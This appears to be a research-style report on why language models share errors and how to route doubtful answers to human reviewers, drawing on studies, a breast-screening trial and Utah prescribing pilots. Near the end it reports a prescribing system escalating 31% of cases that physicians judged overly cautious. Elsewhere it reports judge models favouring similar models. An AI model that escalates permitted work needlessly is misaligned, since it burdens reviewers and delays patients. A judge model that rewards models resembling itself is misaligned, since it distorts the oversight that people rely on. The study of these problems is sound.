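Voting and repeated sampling have worked best in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a set of tests can often show whether an answer is right. With such a check, a system needs only one right answer among its candidates, while a majority vote on a yes/no question needs more than half. Suppose five independent attempts at a problem are each right 30% of the time. At least one is right 83% of the time, but a majority is right only 16% of the time. A perfect check would reduce the system's error rate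 to the all-wrong rate, the share of problems that every attempt gets wrong. More attempts would keep lowering that rate as long as some of them solved problems that earlier attempts had not.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues credit the success of sampling in mathematics to such checks, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Liu's panel did well without them. Liu had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem, then compared choosing its most common answer with choosing the answer favoured by a panel of four models that had each solved the problem separately. Using the panel's choice raised accuracy from 65.4% to 72.6% on 674 olympiad problems and from 36.7% to 56.7% on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition. On GPQA's science questions, the gain was 2.6 points, small enough to be due to chance.

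Voting is also more accurate when the wrong answers differ from one another, as they often do in mathematics. Four right votes out of ten can win if the other six are all different, but not if a tempting wrong answer gets most of those six. Liu's four models never all gave the same wrong answer on the AIME problems, but they did on 14.3% of the MMLU-Pro questions.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues counted only mathematics problems on which the most common reply was wrong, and report that a single wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of the wrong replies. This looks like the opposite finding because errors concentrate on one answer in such problems, which made up 4% to 26% of the full set, depending on the model. On these problems, a vote picks the wrong answer with apparent confidence, while a proof checker or a test can still reject it.

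## Why different models make the same mistakes

Voting and cross-checking work best when models fail on different questions. Engineers once assumed that different programs would likewise fail in different cases, and an experiment in the 1980s tested that assumption.

### A precedent from ordinary software

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately. A computer runs every version on each input and takes the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

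For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed millions of tests.

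The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the million cases. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened in about 126 cases.

About half the faults occurred in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused them. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove unusual faults and leave the common ones.

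Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that failures were not independent for this problem, but groups of three versions still failed less often than single versions. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for a group of three, which is about 17 times lower. If failures had been independent, the group's rate would have been about 0.000001. A later NASA-led study of 20 programs also found that failures were not independent.

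The reply adds that programs often failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. Two systems can therefore fail on the same input without containing the same mistake.

### What makes two models' errors more alike

Kim and colleagues studied the same problem in language models, using answers from 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and 71 on Helm, Stanford's leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% of the time on Hugging Face, far more often than if they had chosen at random. The researchers then estimated how much each shared trait adds to this rate when the other traits stay the same.

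| Trait of the pair | Added to match rate, Helm | Added to match rate, Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Same base architecture | Not available | 7.6 points |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than the company, while on Hugging Face all three had effects of similar size. The traits in the full analysis explained 61% of the variation between pairs on Helm and 34% on Hugging Face.

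Some of the remaining shared mistakes may come from links that companies have not disclosed. Google's text-unicorn model and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

### How the choice of measure changes the conclusion

The match rate used by Kim and colleagues leaves out how often two models are wrong together. Error correlation measures that overlap but ignores whether the wrong answers match. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a third measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

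CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and each question has n options, then

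expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) ÷ (n − 1)

CAPA is 0 when two models agree only as often as independent ones would, and higher when they agree more. If a model's probabilities are unavailable, researchers can assign a probability of 100% to the option it chose.

The next table applies all three measures to hypothetical pairs of models that answer 100 four-option questions. Both models in a pair have the same accuracy.

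| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, each model | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 30 | 20 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Match rate when both are wrong | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Error correlation | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| CAPA | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Pair 1 has the highest possible match rate, although its models give only two matching wrong answers in 100 questions. Pair 2 has a much higher error correlation than Pair 3, yet a program that compares answers would miss twice as many shared errors in Pair 3. CAPA can't distinguish Pair 2 from Pair 3 because it counts agreement on right and wrong answers together. A designer who compares answers should therefore count matching wrong answers directly and use the other measures to study where they come from.

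*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But forecasters can have correlated errors without sharing any flaw. If two of them give every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors will be identical. The comparison with people is also rough, because the human range comes from earlier research.

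Chen shows how much the choice of correlation can matter for a whole pool of models. With an average correlation of 0.78, the statistical method predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of the MATH-500 problems, already well below the actual rate. That correlation is between the hidden scores that the method assumes underlie the models' right/wrong marks. The marks themselves had an average correlation of only 0.53, and using that figure instead lowers the prediction to 0.16%.

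### Judges that favour similar models

Developers often use one model to grade another, and earlier research found that such judges favour their own writing. Goel and colleagues tested whether judges also favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers measured similarity separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

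Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Accuracy explains part of this, since the models most like a good judge also tend to be accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model got 51% right on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

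Shared errors alone can produce this favouritism, even without a preference for familiar writing. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of bias when they used one model's multiple-choice answers as the answer key for the others, so that no judge read anything. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60, of which the judge also gets 55 right. If the two give the same wrong answer to ten questions, the judge's key gives the weaker model 65. A model better than the judge usually loses marks, because the key counts its right answers as wrong where the judge made a mistake. Neither experiment separates the effect of shared errors from any additional preference for familiar reasoning.

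### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Models' errors overlap when some questions are harder than others, even if the models have nothing else in common. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models each err on 2% of the easy ones and 38% of the hard ones, independently within each half. Each model is then wrong on 20% of all questions. Both are wrong on 7.2%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent across all questions, which gives an error correlation of 0.20.

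Difficulty alone does not explain why models choose the same wrong option. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions in their data.

Models sometimes appear to make the same mistake because the test is faulty. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models' answers to the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro. On 160 questions, all 37 models were marked wrong. On seven of those, at least 36 models chose the same option, and in six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. So if nearly all models choose the same answer and it differs from the key, there is good reason to check the key.

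Wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain most of the overlap. Every pair of models in Bradley's data chose the same wrong option more often than chance, and a typical pair had about 4,600 questions that both got wrong. Bradley describes the seven near-unanimous cases as exceptional, but those were the only questions examined this closely.

### Wrong answers that attract

A model favours some wrong options even when it has no basis for choosing them. Bradley took nine reading-comprehension questions, removed the passages, and asked GPT-4o each question 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of them, it picked the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. When Bradley also removed the questions and asked the model to choose from the options alone, it still chose some far more often than others, though not always the ones it had picked before.

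A comparison of seven models on one of these lists suggested that they tend to pick some of the same items. One list is weak evidence, especially one that Bradley chose because GPT-4o had been so confident in its wrong answer.

Multiple-choice options can't be the only reason models choose the same wrong answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report that when several models got the same competition mathematics problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Those problems have no options to choose from, so the models must have made the same slip or taken the same shortcut.

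### Shared training text

Companies train their models on much of the same web text, which could teach the models the same misconceptions. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models from different makers about 300 of the world's writing systems. The models' answers overstated or understated the known frequencies of features such as writing direction in almost the same cases and by almost the same amounts.

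The study attributes the shared mistakes to the web text that all four models learned from. This is the most natural explanation for errors about rarely discussed scripts, but comparing these models can't establish it, because they also have similar designs and went through similar later training. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on separate collections of text.

If models lacked the same areas of knowledge, their answers to questions in one area should be right or wrong together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for such groups of questions in the answers of 24 models. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Without that model, little structure remained. Shared training text may still cause individual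 errors, but this test gives little support to the idea that models lack the same areas of knowledge.

### Training on other models' outputs

Models can also inherit errors from one another. In *Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a series of programming models called X-Coder on material written by other models. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the tasks, DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model wrote the solutions, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the test inputs. X-Coder itself started from an older Qwen model, so it learned from models made by three companies.

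Wu and colleagues ran several solutions on each test and took the majority output as correct. When most of the solutions made the same mistake, they recorded the wrong output as the right answer. People checked 150 tasks and found that 87.3% of the chosen solutions were correct. The researchers did not measure whether X-Coder repeats its teachers' errors, so their work shows how errors could spread between companies but doesn't show how often this happens.

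### Similar tendencies without any knowledge

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models make similar choices when no answer is correct. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each string to several models, and told them to choose A, B, C or D.

Some pairs of models still chose the same letter more often than chance would predict. The researchers measured this with kappa, which accounts for how often each model uses each letter, so a shared bias toward the letter A can't explain the result. The highest kappa was about 0.35. For two models that use all four letters equally often, that means agreeing on about 51% of the strings, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The pattern was similar when the models sampled their answers more randomly.

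The experiment shows that models can respond similarly to the same meaningless text, so shared facts are not the only cause of matching answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the agreement to similar designs and built-in tendencies, but training on similar text could also produce such tendencies, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Goel and colleagues found that a different architecture may not be enough to make models' errors more diverse, which counts against design as the main cause.

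Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compare shared errors to a known weakness of image classifiers, in which an input that fools one classifier often fools others that have learned similar features. Similarly, an input that misleads one language model may also mislead the model that checks it, even if no one wrote the input to deceive.

### Choosing another vendor or another family

A designer can't remove most of these causes but can choose which models to combine. The easiest choice is to use a second model from another provider, which helps a little. Among the 15 models that Chen tested in 2026, the average error correlation on a mix of easier tests was 0.53 for two models from the same provider and 0.46 for two from different providers. On MMLU-Pro, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

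Models in the same family share a design and usually much of their training. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 models that answer questions about pictures. The average correlation between models was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. A correlation of 0.53 is still a large overlap, and Gorbett and colleagues found that a lower correlation between families need not reduce false agreement much.

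Grouping models by family can also hide real differences between them. In Bradley's data, the errors of Llama-3-70B-Instruct were unlike those of every other model, but two closely related models did not stand out in this way. Before relying on an outlier like this, a designer should check how the test scored its answers, because a scoring fault could make a model's errors look unusually independent. An early version of Chen's scoring program misread one model's long replies and got its accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points.

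### Giving each family one vote

When a panel contains several models from one family, their shared errors can outvote the other models. Five of Bugaud's 17 models came from the Qwen2.5-VL family. On 2.5% of the questions in VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, the best single model was right but the panel's accuracy-weighted vote was wrong.

Bugaud's remedy is to hold a vote within each family and then a second vote among the families. This raised accuracy by 26 percentage points on those questions, but lowered it by 1.5 points on a much larger group, the 48% of all questions that both the best model and the ordinary vote got right. The net effect across all questions was a loss of about 0.1 points, because weak families gained as much influence as strong ones.

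Giving stronger families extra weight in the second vote turned this into a gain of 0.5 points over the ordinary weighted vote. The same method lost 0.6 points on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures. Two of the families included models that were right less than half the time on TextVQA, while the large Qwen family was especially good at reading.

A milder correction gives a model less weight the larger its family is, and more weight the more accurate the family's best member is. It improved the results on all three of Bugaud's tests, by 0.2 to 0.3 points. Giving each family one vote is therefore a sensible way to guard against near-copies when the families are about equally good, but risky when they are not.

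### Choosing models by measured difference

Instead of relying on labels, a designer can measure how differently models behave. The compression method of Tieman and Markou does this without marked answers. A file compressor shortens text by exploiting patterns in it, and the method starts from a measure called normalised compression distance:

distance = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ larger of C(x) and C(y)

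Here C(x) and C(y) are the compressed sizes of the two replies, and C(xy) is the compressed size of both in one file. Suppose one reply compresses to 400 bytes and the other to 500. If they compress to 700 bytes together, the distance is (700 − 400) ÷ 500 = 0.6. If they have nothing in common and compress to 900 bytes together, the distance is 1.

The raw distance also depends on the length of the replies and the characters in them. To remove this effect, the researchers scrambled the order of the bytes in every reply, which keeps the length and characters but destroys the structure, and measured the distances again. They then estimated how much of each original distance the scrambled distance predicted, and used the remainder as the score. Pairs with larger raw distances shared slightly more wrong answers, while pairs with higher corrected scores shared fewer, so the correction reversed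 the relationship.

Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 possible groups of five from their 38 models and picked the 200 whose members differed most. They compared these with other groups of similar accuracy on ten benchmarks. A group gave an answer only if at least three of its members agreed.

| Per 100 questions | Most different groups | Groups of similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 72.4 | 71.6 |
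| Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

The groups of models chosen by compression gave about 10% fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. Choosing groups whose replies differed in meaning removed fewer errors. When four of the five models had to agree, the groups chosen by compression mostly answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered.

The gain is real but small, and it applies to questions with fixed answers. It was also measured against other five-model groups, not against the best single model, which often does as well as a panel. Tieman and Markou think the gain is small partly because even models from 20 providers offered little diversity to select from.

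### Whether stronger models share more errors

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy, and the trend was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues found a similar trend with their match rate. Both studies date from early to mid 2025, so neither covers the models of 2026.

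The closest evidence for 2026 comes from Chen's pool of 67 models. Chen writes that the strongest models increasingly fail together on open-ended tasks. The figures show that mid-2026 models share many errors, but they cover only one pool at one time, so they can't show whether the overlap is still growing.

Mistakes in answer keys could create part of the trend. Suppose 3% of a test's questions have a wrong key, and every good model answers those questions correctly. They would account for 15% of the recorded errors of a model with a 20% recorded error rate, but 60% of the recorded errors of one with a 5% rate. The better models would seem to share more of their errors even if their real mistakes were no more alike.

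Two models can also be wrong together less often even as their errors become more correlated. If two models judging yes/no claims are each wrong 20% of the time with an error correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 8.8% of claims. If their successors are each wrong 5% of the time with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on only 3.1%. The newer pair is much safer overall, but when one model is wrong, the other disagrees and exposes the error only 38% of the time, down from 56%.

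## Sending doubtful cases to people

A person can catch errors that every model in a panel shares, for instance by examining a patient or phoning a court clerk. But people are slow and expensive, and they also make mistakes, so a designer has to decide which cases to send them.

### Escalation, full review and spot checks

With escalation, a person decides only the doubtful cases. Under full review, a person decides every case before the answer goes out. In a spot check, a person looks at a random sample, usually after the answers have gone out. Spot checks show how often the system is wrong, even on high-confidence answers, but they prevent few errors because most wrong answers fall outside the sample.

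### When a case is worth sending

Let p be the model's confidence in an answer, L the cost of an error, c the cost of a review and h the reviewer's error rate. Releasing the answer costs (1 − p)L on average. Sending it to the reviewer costs c for the review, plus hL for the errors the reviewer makes. The system should therefore send the case when

(1 − p)L > c + hL

The system should send a case to a reviewer when p < 1 − h − c/L, where p is the system's confidence in its answer, h is the reviewer's error rate, c is the cost of a review and L is the cost of an error. If an error costs $1,000, a review costs $20 and the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, the system should send every case below 1 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 93% confidence.

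The cut-off drops to 75% if an error costs $100 and rises only to 94.8% if it costs $10,000. It never passes 95%, however much an error costs, because above that point the reviewer is more likely to be wrong than the model.

The next table applies these costs to the running example of 1,000 claims, 100 of which the model gets wrong. The larger flag, described earlier, marks 400 answers and catches 80 errors.

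| Policy | Cases reviewed | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 100 | $100,000 |
| Review 200 at random | 200 | 90 | $94,000 |
| Escalate the 200 flagged answers | 200 | 50 | $54,000 |
| Escalate 400 flagged answers | 400 | 40 | $48,000 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 50 | $70,000 |

The larger flag does better because the second 200 answers it marks are right only 90% of the time, which is below the cut-off. The remaining 600 are right 96.7% of the time. Reviewing these 600 as well would cost another $12,000 in reviewers' time and raise errors from 40 to 50, because reviewers who are wrong 5% of the time would introduce more errors than they fixed.

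Like the threshold for withholding answers, the rule needs calibrated confidence. It also needs the reviewer's error rate on the cases the system sends, which may be harder than average.

### Predicting where the person does better

A single value of h doesn't account for people being better at some cases than others. Suppose a model is 85% sure of each of two claims. One is that a published opinion contains a certain quotation, which a reviewer can look up with a 1% chance of error. The other is about how a court would resolve an unsettled question, where the reviewer is wrong 30% of the time. With the costs above, the system should send only the first claim to the reviewer, because the model's estimated 15% chance of error is above the threshold for the first claim (1% + 2%) but below the threshold for the second (30% + 2%).

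Learned deferral trains a program to make this comparison. The program uses past cases to estimate how likely the model and the person are each to be wrong on a new case, so h becomes a prediction for that case.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) tested learned deferral on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. A network alone was right 79% of the time. The researchers simulated experts who recognised the first k categories with 94% accuracy and guessed at random on the rest. For k between 30 and 90, learned deferral was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than a baseline that used confidence scores. Outside that range the two were about equal. The gain is modest, even though the test suited the method by giving the experts a sharp boundary to their knowledge that real reviewers don't have.

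Training can also produce a system that never defers, as happened with an earlier method in the same tests. The network's loss on its training examples approached zero while the expert's stayed constant, so the network always looked like the better choice.

Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, describe a system that chooses both an expert and the information to give that expert, counting a fee for each. They show that simply combining a training objective for each choice can produce the wrong policy. Their method estimates how often one fixed expert errs, then how often each alternative errs when the fixed expert is right and when the fixed expert is wrong, so it accounts for overlap between experts' mistakes.

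Learned deferral needs records of how people performed on many kinds of case. An ordinary escalation system collects these records only for the cases it sends to people, so there is little data on how people would do on the answers it releases. The designer therefore has to send people a random sample of those answers too.

### The Trust or Escalate method

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, designed an escalation system for judge models, which read two replies and predict the one that most people would prefer. It tries cheap judges first:

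1. A small model judges the pair and gets a confidence score.
2. If the score is above that model's threshold, the system accepts the verdict.
3. If it isn't, a stronger model judges the pair, with its own threshold.
4. If the strongest model also falls short, the system gives no verdict, which leaves the case for a person.

The confidence score comes from "simulated annotators". The program shows the model a few preferences from one human annotator and asks which reply is better, then repeats this with examples from other annotators. It averages the probabilities the model gives each reply and uses the higher average as the confidence score. If five simulated annotators give the first reply probabilities of 90%, 80%, 90%, 40% and 50%, the confidence score is 70%.

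On one set of chatbot replies, GPT-4-turbo's AUROC was 0.72 with this method, 0.64 with token probabilities and 0.55 with stated confidence. But using examples with randomly assigned preferences reached 0.71, so most of the gain on that set came from varying the prompt rather than from real people's preferences.

The thresholds guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that accepted verdicts will match the human majority at least 1 − α of the time. The program finds a threshold using cases that people have already judged. It starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step, stopping before the upper bound on disagreement exceeds α. Because it tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, the method does not need Shen's correction for the number of thresholds tried.

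The researchers used 500 judged cases, set δ to 10%, and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data. The table shows the results on chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement.

| Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, accepted above 85% confidence | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, lowest threshold that met the target on the judged cases | 60.9% | 54.4% |
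| *Trust or Escalate* | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The third method fails almost half the time because a threshold that only just meets the target on one sample is about as likely to miss it as to meet it on the next. The full system met the target as often as promised, and GPT-4-turbo made only 17.5% of its judgements.

Whether the system saves money depends on how many annotators it simulates. With five, it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every pair. With one, it cost about two-thirds as much as the GPT-4-turbo baseline, and coverage fell only to 60.9%.

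The guarantee holds for new cases similar to those already judged. It also held when the new replies came from different chatbots, though that is a smaller change than a new subject would be. It covers agreement with people, who can be wrong, and it does not apply to the cases left over.

The cases the system declined to judge were also harder for people. Jung and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair. On average, 90.2% of them chose the majority's answer on pairs the system had judged, compared with 81.5% on pairs it had declined. One person's verdict on a declined pair would therefore match the majority only about four times in five, below the 90% the system had to reach on its own verdicts in that test. A designer who wants the same standard for escalated cases may need several reviewers for each.

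### How readers respond to expressions of doubt

Many systems show the user a doubtful answer with a hedge and let the user decide whether to rely on it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested how people use such hedges. They asked 404 people eight yes/no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory, and let them use any source, including web search. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were right on four questions and wrong on the other four.

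The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group had no AI, and another saw AI answers without hedges. In the other two groups, half of the AI answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") for one group and impersonal ("It's not clear, but…") for the other.

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
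|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Did their own web search | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by nine points. The gain from impersonal hedges was smaller and could be due to chance. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave them out.

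The hedges appeared at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They helped because the AI was wrong half the time, so any extra suspicion was useful. In the first-person group, people were about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), so the hedges seem to have made them warier of the whole system. With a model that is right 90% of the time, random hedges would mostly make people doubt right answers. Hedges that appear more often on wrong answers should work better, but this experiment did not test them.

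The wording of an answer strongly affects whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer under dozens of phrasings. The rate was 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after the neutral "I would answer it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". "I'm pretty sure it's" got only 52%, less than the neutral phrase. Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. The gap between doubt and certainty is far too large to be chance, so an unjustified "I am certain" could do a lot of harm.

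In the medical experiment, people still gave the AI's answer about 73% of the time after a first-person hedge, but that figure includes cases where people reached the same answer through their own research. This may be why the two studies seem to disagree about hedged answers.

### Why a reviewer who sees the answer is not independent

The medical experiment is also a controlled test of automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's answers. Participants were randomly assigned to see the AI's answers or work without them. Those who saw the answers without hedges were ten points less accurate than those who had no AI, and they took longer on each question.

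The averages allow rough estimates of how the AI's answers affected people. When the AI was right, people who saw its unhedged answer were right about 95% of the time, compared with 83% for people who didn't see it. When the AI was wrong, about 67% of those who saw its answer gave the same wrong answer, compared with 34% of those who didn't. At those rates, showing the AI's answers does more good than harm only if the AI is right more than about 73% of the time, and the flagged answers in the running example are right 70% of the time. Professional reviewers may well resist wrong answers better than laypeople, but seeing the AI's answer is most likely to hurt in doubtful cases.

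The reviewer's error rate therefore depends on whether the model was right. Suppose one reviewer works without seeing the model's answers and is wrong 5% of the time. A second reviewer sees the answers, accepts half of the wrong ones and overturns 1% of the right ones. On all 1,000 claims, the first reviewer would make 50 errors and the second 59, so a test on ordinary cases would show little difference between them. On the 200 flagged claims, of which 60 are wrong, the first would leave 10 errors and the second 31.

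A reviewer can decide the case before seeing the model's answer, and the system can then compare the two answers. The same remedy worked for Zhou's judge model, which accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first. Deciding first loses any time the reviewer might have saved by starting from the model's work. Even before seeing the answer, a reviewer who knows that the system escalates only doubtful cases may also become too ready to overturn right answers.

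### A randomised trial in breast screening

The strongest field evidence for letting an AI score decide how much human attention a case gets comes from a breast screening trial. The trial used an image classifier, not a language model, to give each mammogram a risk score.

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries have too few breast radiologists to keep this up. Two readers still miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% to 72% in Germany's double-reading programme.

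The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The radiologists also saw the program's output to help them find tumours.

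*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. The first row of the table comes from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

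| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower, equivalent to about 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of two.

The researchers decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than with double reading. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that the AI-supported method stayed within that margin, but not that it reduced interval cancers.

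The rise in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Extra detections help patients only if the tumours would have caused harm. The position paper argues that most would have, because they were mainly small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

Routing alone can't explain the extra detections, because no mammogram got more than two routine readings in either group, and most in the AI-supported group got only one. The most likely cause is the program's output, which the radiologists could see as they read, though a lighter workload may also have helped. A machine's output can therefore improve human judgement as well as bias it, and here the improvement outweighed any bias.

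*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results, and the AI acted as a third reader. Any image above a set risk score went to a group discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This found more cancers than conventional reading did, but it kept both human readings and so lacked MASAI's main saving.

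The MASAI trial supports routing cases by score when the score ranks them well. Transpara answers one question about one kind of image, and the researchers could learn within a few years which women had cancer. Users ask a language model many different questions, often with no later event that reveals the right answer, so researchers would need to test its confidence in a separate trial.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

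Utah is testing AI prescribing with review that becomes less strict in stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a year-long pilot by Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams and gels to adults without an office visit. The app doesn't prescribe for severe acne and can choose only from approved treatments.

| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
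|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample each week |

The first stage is full review. In the second, the physician can correct a mistake only after the patient has the prescription. The third is spot checking. The model's uncertainty does not determine which cases are reviewed at any stage.

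If a physician finds no errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, by the same calculation Shen used to certify a threshold. After 600 patients without an error, the limit would be 0.5%. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100. That may be acceptable for acne cream but much less so for a drug with dangerous side effects.

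Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) specifies that the state does not endorse the product. It also bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. This liability moves part of L, the cost of an error in the escalation rule, from patients to the company, which gives the company more reason to pay for review.

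In an earlier pilot, Doctronic's system has handled renewals of about 190 common drugs since January 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for instance because the patient needed new lab work. Physicians checked both groups. They agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the rest. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

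Out of 1,000 requests, that comes to 720 recommended renewals, about 65 of which drew objections, and 280 escalations, about 87 of which were unnecessary. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company could tune the system to approve more. The state is less eager to do this and calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. By the escalation rule, 87 unnecessary reviews are reasonable if they come with 193 necessary ones and errors would do serious harm.

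The 91% is harder to interpret than it looks, because some objections may be the physicians' own mistakes. If r is the share of renewals that are really wrong, and a physician misjudges any renewal with probability h, then

share of renewals with an objection = r(1 − h) + (1 − r)h

When 9% of renewals draw objections, r is 4.4% if h is 5% and zero if h is 9%. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, which suggests that ordinary differences of opinion explain many of the objections.

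A second agreement figure, 97%, counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this review could only raise the figure. The test would have been fairer if a second physician had also reviewed some of the renewals that the first approved.

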